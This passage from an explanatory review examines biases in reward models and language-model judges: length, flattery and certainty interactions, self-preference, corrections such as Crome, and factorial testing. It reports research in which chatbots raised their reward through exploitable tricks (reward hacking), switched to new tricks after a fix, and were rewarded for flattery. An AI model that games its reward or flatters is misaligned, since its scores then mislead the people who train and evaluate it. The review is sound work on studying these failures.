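Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. One correction adjusts scores for length with a smooth curve. On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the correlation within prompts. There, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On a set of maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction.

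The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes a bias from the reward model's internal activations. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

In their survey of 30 works on correcting preference-trained models, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another. Five show that true quality fell in some setting, two of them only in the new tests. Another twelve report better results after training but don't measure enough other attributes to rule out that one bias replaced another. The remaining thirteen don't measure the change in quality after training. The finding mostly reflects missing evidence, and many of the corrections may work well.

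As a remedy, they propose training a chatbot, or running best-of-N selection, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then comparing the answers' true quality, length, confidence and flattery. They recommend using at least two different starting models, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. Their proof that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart is less impressive than it sounds, because they define the outcomes by the same measurements. True quality is hard to measure, and attributes that nobody thought to measure can still change.

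*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) supports checking after training. The researchers collected the tricks that a chatbot had used to raise its reward and trained a new reward model to resist them. The next chatbot still raised its reward, mostly by using different tricks, while its score on a separate benchmark fell. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), by contrast, prompts meant to reduce one bias in language models that grade answers had fairly small effects on other biases, and these effects were inconsistent in direction. The paper calls them "cross-bias interactions", but here the term means side effects of a correction rather than departures from an additive prediction.

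Checking the trained chatbot would catch the bonus for combining flattery with certainty. At a bonus of 7β, the share of flattering answers would rise from 3.2% to about 54%, even though the test that added flattery to a plain answer had found no effect. But Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they compare only averages, which can miss other combinations. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are flattering and half sound certain, with the two attributes independent, and the reward model gives a bonus to answers with both attributes or neither. Training would make those answers more common while leaving each attribute's share at 50%. A developer should therefore also count how often pairs of attributes occur together.

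### Causal rubrics

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to make a reward model ignore unwanted attributes without listing them. Their method, Crome, asks a language model to identify the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then creates two kinds of training pairs:

- *Causal pairs* contain an answer and a rewrite that improves or worsens one of these qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
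- *Neutral pairs* put two existing answers under an unrelated question. Since neither is relevant, the reward model learns to score them equally.

The training loss for a neutral pair with a score difference of Δ is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is smallest when Δ is zero.

The paper's theoretical analysis treats each quality attribute and each unwanted attribute as present or absent. It allows for interactions by letting the learned reward include products of the two kinds, such as a bonus for flattery only in accurate answers. Under its assumptions, training on causal pairs recovers the true reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of unwanted attributes.

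However, causal pairs can't reveal a bonus for two unwanted attributes together. Suppose the reward contains the terms

a·c + d·c·s + e·s·t,

where c is accuracy, s is flattery and t is certainty. Changing c from 0 to 1 changes the reward by a + d·s. Comparing flattering and plain answers therefore reveals d, the interaction between accuracy and flattery. The term e·s·t is the same before and after the change, so it cancels. In the analysis the unwanted attributes stay fixed when a quality changes, so no number of ideal causal pairs would reveal e.

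That leaves the neutral pairs to remove such a bonus, and they may fail because a reward model could learn to ignore style in off-topic answers but still reward it in relevant ones. Another version of Crome avoids this problem by keeping the original question and rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content but not its style. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models still rank answers correctly after changes that preserve their meaning. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, the standard test without those changes.

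With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome ranked 87.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method for making reward models more robust. It also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Much of Crome's advantage therefore comes from ranking responses better in general, not from being less sensitive to wording.

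Srivastava and colleagues also cite best-of-N results as evidence that Crome resists rare unwanted attributes, which are more likely to appear when N is large. GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome selected with those that an ordinary reward model selected:

| Answers to choose from | Crome's choice better | Ordinary model's choice better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

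In both cases, Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that were not ties. The larger N produced fewer ties but no greater advantage, so these results don't show special resistance to rare attributes. Even with 32 answers, a combination that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear only about 3% of the time.

### Factorial tests of reward models and judges

There is little direct evidence of interactions in reward models. Most of the relevant tests concern language-model judges, which are general-purpose models that developers prompt to grade answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic change in score when only surface attributes differ, and describes this definition as the field's convention. Researchers usually report a separate result for each bias. For example, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) runs the same nine bias tests on eight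 specialised decision models and seven language-model judges.

A *factorial test* crosses the values of two or more features, as a quartet does. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect maths solutions. They found that pairs of persuasion techniques often raised one judge's scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they published results for only the ten strongest of 21 pairs.

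Formatting can also interact with length. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), judges chose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point in front. How often they preferred the bulleted version depended on the answer's length, so a test on short answers could give the wrong result for long ones.

The clearest factorial tests concern authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas, which contain no trace of a model's writing style. They varied the stated source ("your own selection" or "another language model") and the actual source independently, and collected 4,800 ratings. The label "your own selection" raised the average rating by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. The interaction between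 stated and actual source was not significant, and was about 0.03 points or less based on the published averages. However, averaging over the ten models could hide interactions that go in opposite directions in different models.

A preregistered test in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found an interaction in a single judge, a DeepSeek model. Telling the judge that it had written an answer made it slightly harsher when the claim was true and more lenient when the claim was false. The interaction was −0.106 (95% interval −0.178 to −0.035). However, the judge's own answers and the other model's answers were different sets, which may have differed in difficulty. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate this explanation from the judge recognising its own work.

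Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, crossed four families of judges with answers from the same four families, giving 9,312 judgements. Judges favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points compared with other judges of the same answers. This is an interaction between the judge and the answer rather than between two attributes of an answer. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts, so a factorial test that ignored position could easily produce misleading results.

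Other studies look for interactions by predicting preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that sentiment and politeness each have almost no relationship with preference. It suggests that such features help a model in combination, but does not test the combinations directly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models with and without interactions on three tasks and found that pairwise interactions improved prediction by only 0.001 to 0.002. This suggests that large interactions affecting many answers are unusual in those data. The result is weak evidence about rare ones, because a combination found in 0.1% of answers would barely affect average accuracy, however large its bonus was.

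*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures interactions in a learned reward by varying two features over a grid, subtracting the average effect of each, and examining what remains. Its features are distances to exhibits, but the same calculation would work for properties of text such as length and flattery. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so each answer in a quartet of answers needs to be scored only once. Writing the four answers is harder than scoring them. Hedging takes words, for example, so a tester who crosses length with certainty has to lengthen the confident answers without adding information that deserves a higher score.
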